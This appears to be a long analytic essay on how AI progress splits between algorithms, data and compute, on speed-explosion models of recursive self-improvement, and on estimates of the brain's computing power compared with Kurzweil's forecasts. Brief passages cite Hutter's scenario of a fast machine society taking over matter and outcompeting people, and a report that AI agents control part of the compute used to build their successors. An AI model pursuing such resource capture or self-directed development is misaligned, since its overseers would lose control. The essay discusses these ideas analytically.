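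Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by experiment. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then took to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten. When they added published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, the total was still under 100.

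Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help only at large scale. The biggest was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Transformers have a better scaling exponent, so their advantage grows with compute. It was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and the researchers extrapolate a 352-fold advantage at 2023 levels of compute. Dividing compute better between parameters and text gave a further 3.7-fold gain.

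In a version revised in 2026, their total for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, about a sixth of the earlier estimate. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of it in logarithmic terms. They extrapolated a long way, since their largest networks had only 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have performed better. If the total is right, methods' share falls from 38 to about 33 percent.

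That share is less meaningful than it looks, because an improvement that works only at large scale needs both the idea and the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version as a formula,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms achieve nothing until compute catches up. The same paper also suggests that researchers may have developed large-scale methods precisely because compute was growing. Had it stayed flat, they might have found better methods for small machines, and the small-scale gains might then have been larger than Gundlach and colleagues measured.

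The effect of better data also needs to be measured separately. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, while better designs helped only as much as multiplying it by 3.7. They caution that design work still mattered, mainly because it kept very large training runs from breaking down. They also think careful selection of data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything.

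Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", though it also counts algorithms and data as crucial. But better hardware explains only part of the growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from Moore's law at about 32-fold over ten years, only 1.5 of the seven powers of ten. Chips designed for AI improved faster than that, but much of the rest of the growth came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

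These figures allow a rough test of Schmidhuber's forecast on language. He helped invent the LSTM, and in 2006 he considered it the most powerful practical method of its kind. By the 3,360-fold estimate, an LSTM trained with a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations would only match a 2023-style model trained with about 4 × 10¹⁸. GPT-3's design needed thousands of times more operations than that before it could add three-digit numbers. So faster hardware without a fundamentally new algorithm would probably have produced a much weaker language model by 2023.

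### The falling price of a benchmark score

Prices show how quickly methods and hardware together make an existing ability cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study from September 2026 that tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question with a version of o3. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

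The price of computing fell only about a sixth as fast as the cost of a given score, so cheaper hardware can explain about a sixth of that decline on a logarithmic scale. Better and smaller models, along with competition, probably account for most of the rest. The cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance.

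Users may not see such savings. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token. Estimates of the savings also vary greatly with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier figures that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. All measure the cost of matching a result that some model had already achieved, so they are of little use for estimating what it takes to gain a new ability.

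### What the models of 2026 can do

Lorica, writing in December 2026, notes that improvements in pretraining loss have come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that many benchmarks have become obsolete. On the science exam in the Epoch AI price study, which has multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, even GPT-5.6 Luna gets about three-quarters of the questions right, at a tiny fraction of a cent each.

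Over many attempts at the same questions, GPT-3 would have produced every right answer. But it is very hard to believe that it could have picked them out from the wrong ones, even if it had run a million times longer. The advance from GPT-3 to the models of 2026 is therefore qualitative in any useful sense.

Sceptics who thought machines of this kind would never handle PhD-level science questions were wrong. So were some who named a specific missing ingredient, as GPT-3's developers did when discussing the Word in Context test. But Pinker's remark that processing power is not "pixie dust" is correct if we read it literally, because the successful systems also needed transformers, vast amounts of human writing and reinforcement learning.

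People who credited hardware alone were right that computing would matter enormously. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that using the methods of 2023 with the training budgets of 2012 would have produced a gain of less than 100-fold. That would not have been enough to produce a modern language model. Those who credit hardware can also point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers with little computing power might never have noticed its value. Cheap computing helped researchers find the right methods as well as run them, but someone still had to invent the transformer before they could use faster machines to discover its advantages.

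## Whether faster machine researchers would build smarter machines

If machines could do research, faster hardware might lead to better designs, because a machine researcher that thinks faster would get more done each year and could spend some of that time designing a smarter machine. This wouldn't show that speed alone is enough, since the new ability would come from the new design, and a slower researcher might eventually reach the same design. But whether the ability came from speed or design would matter much less in practice if the faster researcher needed a day to find what would take the slower one a thousand years.

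### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave an early mathematical version of this idea. He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years because computer scientists keep improving it. Once a machine can do computer science as well as a person, buying more machines is in effect hiring more computer scientists, which makes the next machines cheaper.

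Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

According to the first equation, the community grows faster when people spend more or when computing is cheaper. In the second, the growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Combining the equations gives

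dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the c² term, c reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about four and a half years if R = 1, which means spending enough each year to match the whole human community at the starting price. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending and a little over 21 with a hundredth.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He warned that when an infinity appears in science, the equations have usually stopped being valid. He still thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

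His model adds more machine researchers rather than faster ones, so it concerns parallel capacity. In an afterthought, he suggested that one large machine would beat many separate ones, because its parts could share their thoughts in full, while human colleagues have to put theirs into words. Hutter is more doubtful. He notes that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but that this may not continue as groups grow, and he sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and its intelligence.

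### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The version with faster researchers became well known through a mailing-list argument in November 1996. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that faster hardware would overcome any such difficulty. Computing speed doubles every two years, he reasoned, because a doubling takes researchers two years of work. If the researchers are themselves programs running on the new computers, they do the next two years of work in one year, the two years after that in six months, and so on. The total time in years is

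2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the four years after machines reach human level. This runaway is called a speed explosion.

Hanson objected that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that the doublings would continue. Another subscriber replied to the first objection that the machines in the story start with human-level intelligence, so "advances in speed alone" are enough from then on. That is a fair answer if the only goal is more speed, but it doesn't answer the second objection, because designing faster computers may get harder.

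Suppose each doubling takes g times as much work as the one before. The researchers also become twice as fast with each doubling, so each one takes g/2 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years and g is less than 2, all the doublings together take 4/(2 − g) years. With g = 1 that is Yudkowsky's four years, and with g = 1.5 it is eight. If g is exactly 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. If g is more than 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. Solomonoff's model has the same threshold if we also assume that each doubling of x takes more research than the last.

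The history of chips suggests, though not conclusively, that g is below 2. If each doubling had taken twice as much work as the last, twenty doublings would have multiplied the work by about a million, and the number of chip designers hasn't grown that much. However, the designers' own computers also became vastly faster, and it's hard to know how much of the work they did.

Eugene Leitl, who also took part in the argument, denied that computer speed was doubling steadily. He thought computers were already close to saturation, because memory bandwidth was hardly rising and chip makers would soon reach the limits of printing circuits with light. He was right that memory would lag behind, but he predicted saturation too early. Clock rates kept climbing until about 2005, and the amount of arithmetic a chip can do has grown enormously since.

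### Where the series breaks

The series also assumes that only the researchers' speed determines how long a doubling takes. By the twentieth doubling, they would have about two minutes to design, build and install the next computer. By the fiftieth, they would have about a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels 34 metres in that time, and no factory could do anything.

A delay that nobody can shorten is enough to keep computing speed from becoming infinite. Suppose that making the chips takes three months of each two-year cycle, and that this time can't be reduced. However fast the designers become, speed could then double at most four times a year. It would still grow up to 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold before.

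Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably rule out infinite computation in finite time. But he says today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would produce something close enough to a singularity for most purposes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes growth like Solomonoff's as hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the quantity itself instead of staying constant as in exponential growth. According to the report, friction in natural systems usually bends such growth into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when this would happen to AI research, since its automation has only just begun.

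Economic growth appears to have accelerated suddenly before. Hutter cites Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thinks that machine intelligence could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. The two earlier jumps show that growth can speed up dramatically, but they are weak evidence that a third will follow. They also don't show that faster thinking would cause one, since human brains ran at about the same speed throughout both.

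### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers separated the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion. The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better still, which could do the same again. Chalmers pointed out that either explosion could happen without the other, since machines might only run the same mind faster and faster, or might become more and more intelligent on hardware of constant speed.

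Gains in speed and intelligence work best together. Chalmers imagines that each generation of machines takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. After 20 generations, the machines are a million times faster and, if we can measure intelligence on such a scale, 6.7 times more intelligent. This takes just under four years of ordinary time, compared with 40 without the speed-up. The speed-up makes the gain in intelligence arrive sooner, but the gain itself depends on the assumption that every generation can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself.

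A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, questions that kind of assumption using the example of computer chess. Chess programs' ratings rose in a straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially. If machine researchers improve in the same way, exponential growth in these resources will bring only steady gains.

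This objection works better against an intelligence explosion on its own than against the combined version. At about 73 rating points per doubling, the 20 doublings in Chalmers's example would add nearly 1,500 points in four years, even though each doubling helped no more than the last. The objection also depends on the scale used to measure skill. Hutter describes a program whose skill I climbs steadily towards perfect play at I = 1. Measured as 1/(1 − I), the same skill rises sharply to infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since near-perfect play is only slightly worse than perfect play. But a world with richer problems than chess may have no perfect score to approach.

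### Hutter's agent and world

According to Hutter, who would notice a speed explosion depends on what gets faster. If the simulated society he imagines kept speeding up along with its surroundings, its members could in the limit live through an endless future while the universe outside came to a halt. If extra computing power only adds people to the society, no individual thinks faster or better, though the society may make more inventions per year.

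If the world speeds up but an agent does not, the agent gets more information for each action but has less time to think about it. Hutter compares this to having very slow colleagues who suddenly start answering promptly. A fast agent in a slow world has more time to think but gets less information for each action.

People outside might understand less and less of what the fast society was doing. For a while they could record it and replay it in slow motion, falling further behind as they watched, but eventually their recording equipment would be too slow to keep up. Hutter also expects an advanced society to compress its information. Perfectly compressed data looks like random noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression, so outsiders might see only noise.

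That conclusion seems right for a society that keeps to itself. It's less convincing for one that does research for the outside world, because even someone who can't follow the design of a working fusion reactor can tell it isn't noise. Hutter himself expects the insiders to send blueprints to ordinary factories. If the society keeps taking over matter to build computers, he thinks outsiders will notice it as a competitor for resources and probably lose to it.

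A machine researcher studying chemistry or medicine is like that fast agent, because it has to wait for each experiment to finish.

### Experiments take time

The writer Kevin Kelly's central objection to the singularity was that research also depends on experiments, which faster thinking cannot replace. In a 2008 essay he used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems like ageing. Biologists have to grow cells, treat animals and follow patients, and living things change at their own pace. A machine that designed a five-year patient trial would still have to wait five years for the full results.

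Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from parallel processors, also shows how much this matters. Suppose that 90 percent of a project is work that machines can do a million times faster, and the other 10 percent is waiting for experiments. The whole project then runs

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10⁶) = 9.9999

times faster. A ten-year project takes one year, nearly all of it waiting, and making the machines another million times faster would save less than five minutes.

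But the 10 percent could shrink, because researchers with almost unlimited time to think can choose their experiments more carefully. For example, if exactly one of 1,024 equally likely explanations is right, testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. Ten yes-or-no experiments are enough if each rules out half of the remaining explanations. If better planning cut the waiting to a fifth, the project would run 50 times faster instead of ten. But no amount of thinking would let nine yes-or-no experiments reliably pick out one explanation from 1,024.

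Researchers can also replace some experiments with simulations, which do get faster as computers improve. Kelly replied that a simulation runs faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and that people still have to check it against reality. This is a serious problem for a drug whose side effects nobody understands, but much less of one for an aircraft wing, because engineers already know the relevant physics. Kelly's objection therefore rules out instant progress in every field, but allows very fast progress in some.

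### Computing for AI experiments

Kelly's objection may apply less to AI research than to medicine, because most AI experiments are computer runs. If chips get faster, the machine researchers and their experiments speed up together. But if better software makes the researchers faster while the number of chips stays the same, they will come up with ideas faster than they can test them. They also need some of those chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

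How much this would hold them back depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. If research output were the square root of thinking multiplied by experimental computing, a million times more thinking would give a thousand times more output from the same chips. If every idea instead needed a fixed amount of experimental computing, extra thinking would add almost nothing once all the chips were in use. The formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is similar to the second case, since better algorithms stop helping until training compute catches up.

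Gundlach and colleagues' work on past progress also suggests a serious limit. If the most valuable methods look unimpressive in small experiments, a million machine researchers with small computers might all reject them. But Gundlach and colleagues were able to measure how each method's advantage grew across small networks and extrapolate to larger ones. If machines learned to do this reliably, they would need far fewer large experiments.

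The stock of computing also grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. These multiply to about a tenfold increase a year in effective computing, meaning the amount of hardware that today's methods would need to get the same results. An experiment that takes up a whole data centre this year might need a tenth of one next year. If investment and algorithmic efficiency stopped growing, cheaper hardware alone would take nearly six years to give the same increase.

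Genewein and colleagues don't think anyone can yet say how these gains translate into ability. With exponential growth in effective computing, capability would rise in a straight line if each equal step took ten times more computing, and exponentially if capability grew in proportion to computing. Machine researchers could speed up either kind of growth. They could have some effect without running the whole process, since AI systems may already be producing better training data for their successors.

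### What AI laboratories report

AI now does a large part of the programming at leading companies. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent a year later. People still review the code. Google also said that engineers working with AI agents finished one complex code migration (moving software from one system to another) six times faster than they could have a year earlier.

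These numbers do not measure how much faster research would go. If programming took half a researcher's time and became six times faster, the researcher's work as a whole would go only 1.7 times faster. The company also chose the migration as an example, and moving existing code is probably easier to automate than deciding what to try next.

In early 2026, Joel Becker of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, said in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* that AI tools were probably "meaningfully speeding up" the people who build better AI, but that AI couldn't yet improve itself. Later that year, leading figures at the main Western laboratories signed a statement, which Clark reproduces, saying that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They also said it was hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

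Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and investment.

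The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression the following month. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and that AI now helps to design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu didn't say that the process runs without people, but *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next models.

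The difference may be partly one of tone, since a safety report and a newspaper interview have different purposes. But both accounts can be true, because the October report compared the pace of progress with its earlier trend, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining what had produced the recent gains. If each step is getting harder, as Hanson suggested in 1996, AI could be doing a lot of the work just to keep progress steady. Frequent releases don't settle whether progress is speeding up, because the four models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, not successive steps in ability.

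A better test would be whether capability starts to rise faster without a matching increase in spending on chips. Google's October findings don't show such a rise, though they cover only one company at an early stage of automation.

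## Counting the brain's operations

Kurzweil's hardware dates depend on how quickly computers improve and on how many operations per second the brain performs. Engineers can measure how quickly computers improve, but estimating the brain's speed requires deciding what in a brain corresponds to one operation of a computer. Depending on that decision, researchers' estimates range from 10¹² operations per second to more than 10²¹.

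### Kurzweil's own figures

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil treated each connection between two neurons as a small calculator. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶.

This estimate assumes that every connection always works at full rate. Kurzweil considered it conservatively high and noted that other estimates were 10 to 1,000 times lower.

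By 2005, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil had changed his method. He starts with the computing needed to imitate parts of the brain that engineers can already imitate, and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a program could detect edges and motion as well as the retina does with 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retinal tissue involved, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. Lloyd Watts, who builds computer models of hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹. The regions responsible contain about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so this also gives 10¹⁴. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, which comes to 10¹⁵ for 100 billion neurons.

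Kurzweil then used 10¹⁶, ten times the highest of these results, to be on the safe side. He gave a higher figure, 10¹⁹, for copying a particular person's mind, because a copy would have to reproduce more of what happens inside each neuron.

This method avoids having to define one operation of a neuron, but it assumes that the program does the same job as the tissue. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that besides finding edges, the retina can anticipate motion, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

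Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. The brain is between a thousand and a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether we compare mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, and the newer networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, so estimates made by the same method span eight powers of ten.

Kurzweil uses a lower number in his latest book than in either of the earlier ones. According to the book review *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), he puts the brain at 10¹⁴ calculations per second and adds that if this isn't enough, computers will soon afterwards be able to simulate the proteins in every neuron. He had derived the same figure from Moravec and Watts in 2005, so he may have just dropped the safety margin. In a June interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says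 Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave a still lower figure, saying that matching people would take "about a trillion calculations per second". He had just been quoting speeds per dollar, so he may have meant a trillion for each dollar.

### Other estimates

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied the same kinds of quantities as Kurzweil, but assumed five times as many connections and about five bits per signal. He estimated roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second.

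Carlsmith's estimate is probably the most thorough. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusts most is based on how often spikes arrive at synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second. If working out the effect of each arrival takes between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Working out when each neuron fires takes about as many again. He expects learning and the brain's other chemical signals to add comparatively little, mostly because they are slower or rarer.

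Carlsmith's estimate differs most from Kurzweil's 1999 calculation in the firing rate. Kurzweil used 200 per second, 200 to 2,000 times Carlsmith's figure. Carlsmith's estimate partly offsets this by assuming more synapses and more arithmetic per spike.

Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to do whatever a human brain can do, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10 percent.

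A physical argument supports that upper figure. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. This limits the brain's computing only if each useful operation erases at least one bit, which seems likely for warm, noisy cells but isn't certain.

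AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers on communication, using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. It estimates the brain's performance at between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, at most about ten times that of the best supercomputers of the time. This could be a fairer comparison than arithmetic, because a brain may spend most of its effort moving signals. It also favours the brain, since chips have improved much faster at arithmetic than at moving data.

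The estimate rises steeply for reproducing the brain itself. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom listed what a real-time simulation of a human brain would need at different levels of detail, four of which are shown below.

| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
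| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10²² |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The table shows how much the estimated number of operations per second depends on the level of detail a model of the brain needs. Neuroscientists don't yet know what that level is, though nobody thinks a brain needs 10⁴³ operations per second to play chess.

### A neuron as a whole network

The deep-learning researcher Tim Dettmers thinks that most estimates leave out too much of what neurons do. In a 2015 blog post, he complained that Kurzweil was relying on outdated neuroscience and treating neurons as simple switches. A neuron receives most of its input through branches called dendrites. Dendrites can produce their own electrical spikes, which strengthen the signals in neighbouring branches, but older models treated them as passive cables. Dettmers therefore thinks a single neuron does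 roughly the work of a small convolutional network, a kind of neural network that detects the same patterns anywhere in an image.

Dettmers used this comparison to estimate the brain's computing power. For each of the 50 billion granule cells in the cerebellum, he assumed four dendrites with three branches each and a memory of five time steps, which makes a grid of 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 weights. For each of the 100 million or so Purkinje cells, which are far larger, he used a grid of 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 weights. He then calculated how much arithmetic these cells would need if they ran as convolutional networks, and estimated that the brain performs 1.075 × 10²¹ operations per second. He called this a lower bound because it leaves out learning and the activity of proteins and genes, among other things. He concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely.

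A more direct experiment points to a similar number. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, started from a detailed computer model of one large neuron from a rat's cortex. They fed the model many patterns of input and trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire. A network needed between five and eight layers to do this well. When they removed one type of receptor from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the complexity therefore came from how that receptor makes the dendrites respond. Carlsmith notes that an earlier version of this work could imply about 10²¹ operations per second for the whole brain, or 10¹⁰ for each of its 10¹¹ neurons. His own preferred range allows at most a million per neuron.

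These results are good evidence that a neuron does much more than add up its inputs and compare the sum to a threshold, but weaker evidence that a machine needs 10²¹ operations per second to think. A large artificial network can be a very inefficient way to imitate something, and Beniaguev and colleagues used theirs to imitate a simulated neuron, down to the exact timing of its spikes. If the brain averages over many noisy neurons, much of that detail may not affect what a person does.

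Simulating the exact voltages inside a computer chip takes far more arithmetic than the chip itself performs, because a single flip of one switch takes many calculations to simulate. An estimate of the chip's computing power based on such a simulation would be far too high. Carlsmith lists this as one reason why methods that start from neurons may overestimate the brain's computing power.

Dettmers considers it arrogant to expect better algorithms than the brain's when nobody knows how the brain learns. He sees some truth in the usual reply that aeroplanes fly well without copying birds, but he asks how engineers should decide which biological details to leave out. Language models and chess programs suggest that they can leave out a lot, at least for some abilities. Dettmers's figure also comes almost entirely from the cerebellum. He believes the cerebellum is important for abstract thought,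 but Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, points out that people whose cerebellum doesn't fully work can still direct their actions, though they have to concentrate and may have poor coordination. If losing most of the counted operations mainly affects a person's coordination, the count is a poor measure of intelligence.

### Kurzweil's hardware dates

In 1999, Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second around 2010. He expected personal computers costing around $1,000 to reach that speed in about 2020 if they used chips designed for neural networks, and in 2025 if they didn't. He also thought neural-network calculations would make up most of computing by 2020, which was a good guess about the industry's direction.

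Supercomputers passed Kurzweil's mark about three years late, in 2013, when China's Tianhe-2 reached 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on Linpack, the standard test. But Dettmers cites a result about a sixtieth as high, 0.58 × 10¹⁵, on a newer test that requires more communication between processors, so even a computer's operations per second depend on what it is doing.

The forecasts of what $1,000 would buy have been much less accurate. Kurzweil predicted, according to a list in Computerwoche, that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020. According to Carlsmith, Nvidia's V100, a leading chip that year, cost around $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 10¹³, a thousandth of the forecast. Gaming cards offered more computation per dollar but still fell far short of the forecast.

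If that price improves 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2026. Kurzweil's figures are higher. He told Science Friday that a dollar bought 135 billion calculations per second, but in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* he says half a trillion. He describes both as a 75 quadrillion-fold gain since 1939, which only the second figure fits. Extending the second figure from 2024 to 2026 at the same rate gives about 10¹⁵ for $1,000. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, which may explain much of the difference.

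$1,000 now buys between a hundredth and a tenth of what Kurzweil expected it to buy in 2020. *Will our children become cyborgs?* fits a line to the price chart in the 2024 book and finds a tenfold improvement every 61 months. At that rate, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ operations per second between 2031 and 2036.

Nearly all of the error comes from Kurzweil's assumption in 1999 that hardware for neural networks would double in power every year, which meant 23 doublings between 1997 and 2020. The reviewer's line implies a doubling every 18.4 months, or 15 doublings over the same period. The difference of eight doublings is a factor of 256. Kurzweil's 2001 graph curved upwards, but he later told Science Friday that the record forms "an absolutely straight line" on a logarithmic graph, so he seems to have given up the idea that the growth itself is speeding up.

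Kurzweil forecast when $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second. If the brain needs only 10¹⁴, then by about 2024 $1,000 could buy a computer that matched it, and his dates look fairly good. But lowering the target a hundredfold afterwards doesn't make his original forecast right.

The slower growth matters more for Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he chose that year. He estimated the capacity of all human brains at 10²⁶ operations per second, based on 10 billion people at 10¹⁶ each. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing capacity and the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts found it unclear why the singularity should come only at that point, since he expected a year's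 production to equal all human brains as early as the 2030s.

At a tenfold gain every 61 months, however, $1,000 would buy only about 5 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2045. A trillion dollars would add 5 to 50 times the capacity of all human brains, rather than a billion times. That increase would still be enormous, but it would not support Kurzweil's reason for choosing 2045.

Kurzweil has argued that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, because exponential growth would make up for even a billionfold error in about 25 years. But a billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, or 46 years at 18.4 months each. At that rate, if the brain needs 10²¹ operations per second instead of 10¹⁶, the delay is about 25 years.

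The largest computers reach a given speed before cheap ones do. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that took first place on the Linpack list in 2024, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on very precise 64-bit numbers. Each processor in Nvidia's GB300 systems can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ per second on 16-bit numbers, so an AI data centre with 100,000 of them can perform at most about 2 × 10²⁰. That equals 200,000 brains by Carlsmith's central figure, but a fifth of one brain by Dettmers's.

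### Had computers overtaken the brain by 2009?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci used the comparison to argue against people who expect a singularity. In 2009, after hearing a talk by Chalmers, he said that engineers could already build machines with far more computing power and speed than the human mind. Since these machines were nowhere near intelligent, he concluded that the problem couldn't be a lack of power or speed.

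He was right about serial speed, because circuits had been millions of times faster than neurons for years. His claim about power is much less certain, because only the lowest estimates of the brain's operations per second would put computers far ahead. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2009 performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on Linpack. That is nearly twice Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, but less than a fifth of the 10¹⁶ in Kurzweil's 2005 book and about one 600,000th of Dettmers's estimate.

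No one had used such a machine in a way that would test the idea, either. Supercomputers were mostly running scientific simulations, and a computer that forecasts the weather will not become intelligent however large it is. A fair test would need a learning program and enough computing power to train it. Training a program takes far more computing than running it afterward. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which played about 5 million games against itself during training.

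Pigliucci's argument shows that hardware isn't enough without a suitable program, which Kurzweil accepts, but it doesn't show that more hardware wouldn't help. Neural networks of a kind that already existed in 2009 became far more capable once researchers had the computing power to train larger ones, so a lack of computing power was part of the problem.

### From equal operations to equal ability

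Suppose neuroscientists agreed that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an engineer built a machine that matched it. The machine would do nothing useful until someone gave it a program. Two such machines could perform the same number of operations while one proved theorems and the other added zeros.

A count of operations leaves out what a system has learned. By Dettmers's figures, a child has at least 50% more synapses than an adult. Kurzweil's 1999 method would therefore give the child more computing power, although the adult knows far more. Learning to read also gives a person an important ability, but it would not noticeably change an estimate that is uncertain by several powers of ten.

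At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain would take about 80 years to perform the 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations that Google used to train its language model PaLM. A long human life and PaLM's training may therefore involve about the same amount of arithmetic, but with very different results. PaLM processed more text than anyone could read in 80 years, without ever seeing or touching anything.

The count also leaves out memory, for which estimates differ too. Kurzweil's 1999 figure was 10¹⁵ bits, while the reviewer gives his 2005 figure as about 10¹³.

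Carlsmith compares making such an estimate to studying one bridge in order to build another. Someone who wants to cross a river with bricks can study the one existing bridge they know of to work out how many bricks would be enough. A clever builder may need fewer, and if the old bridge is made of steel, no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to it. Similarly, we might learn from studying the brain that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough for human-level ability, but we wouldn't learn the minimum needed or how to arrange the operations.

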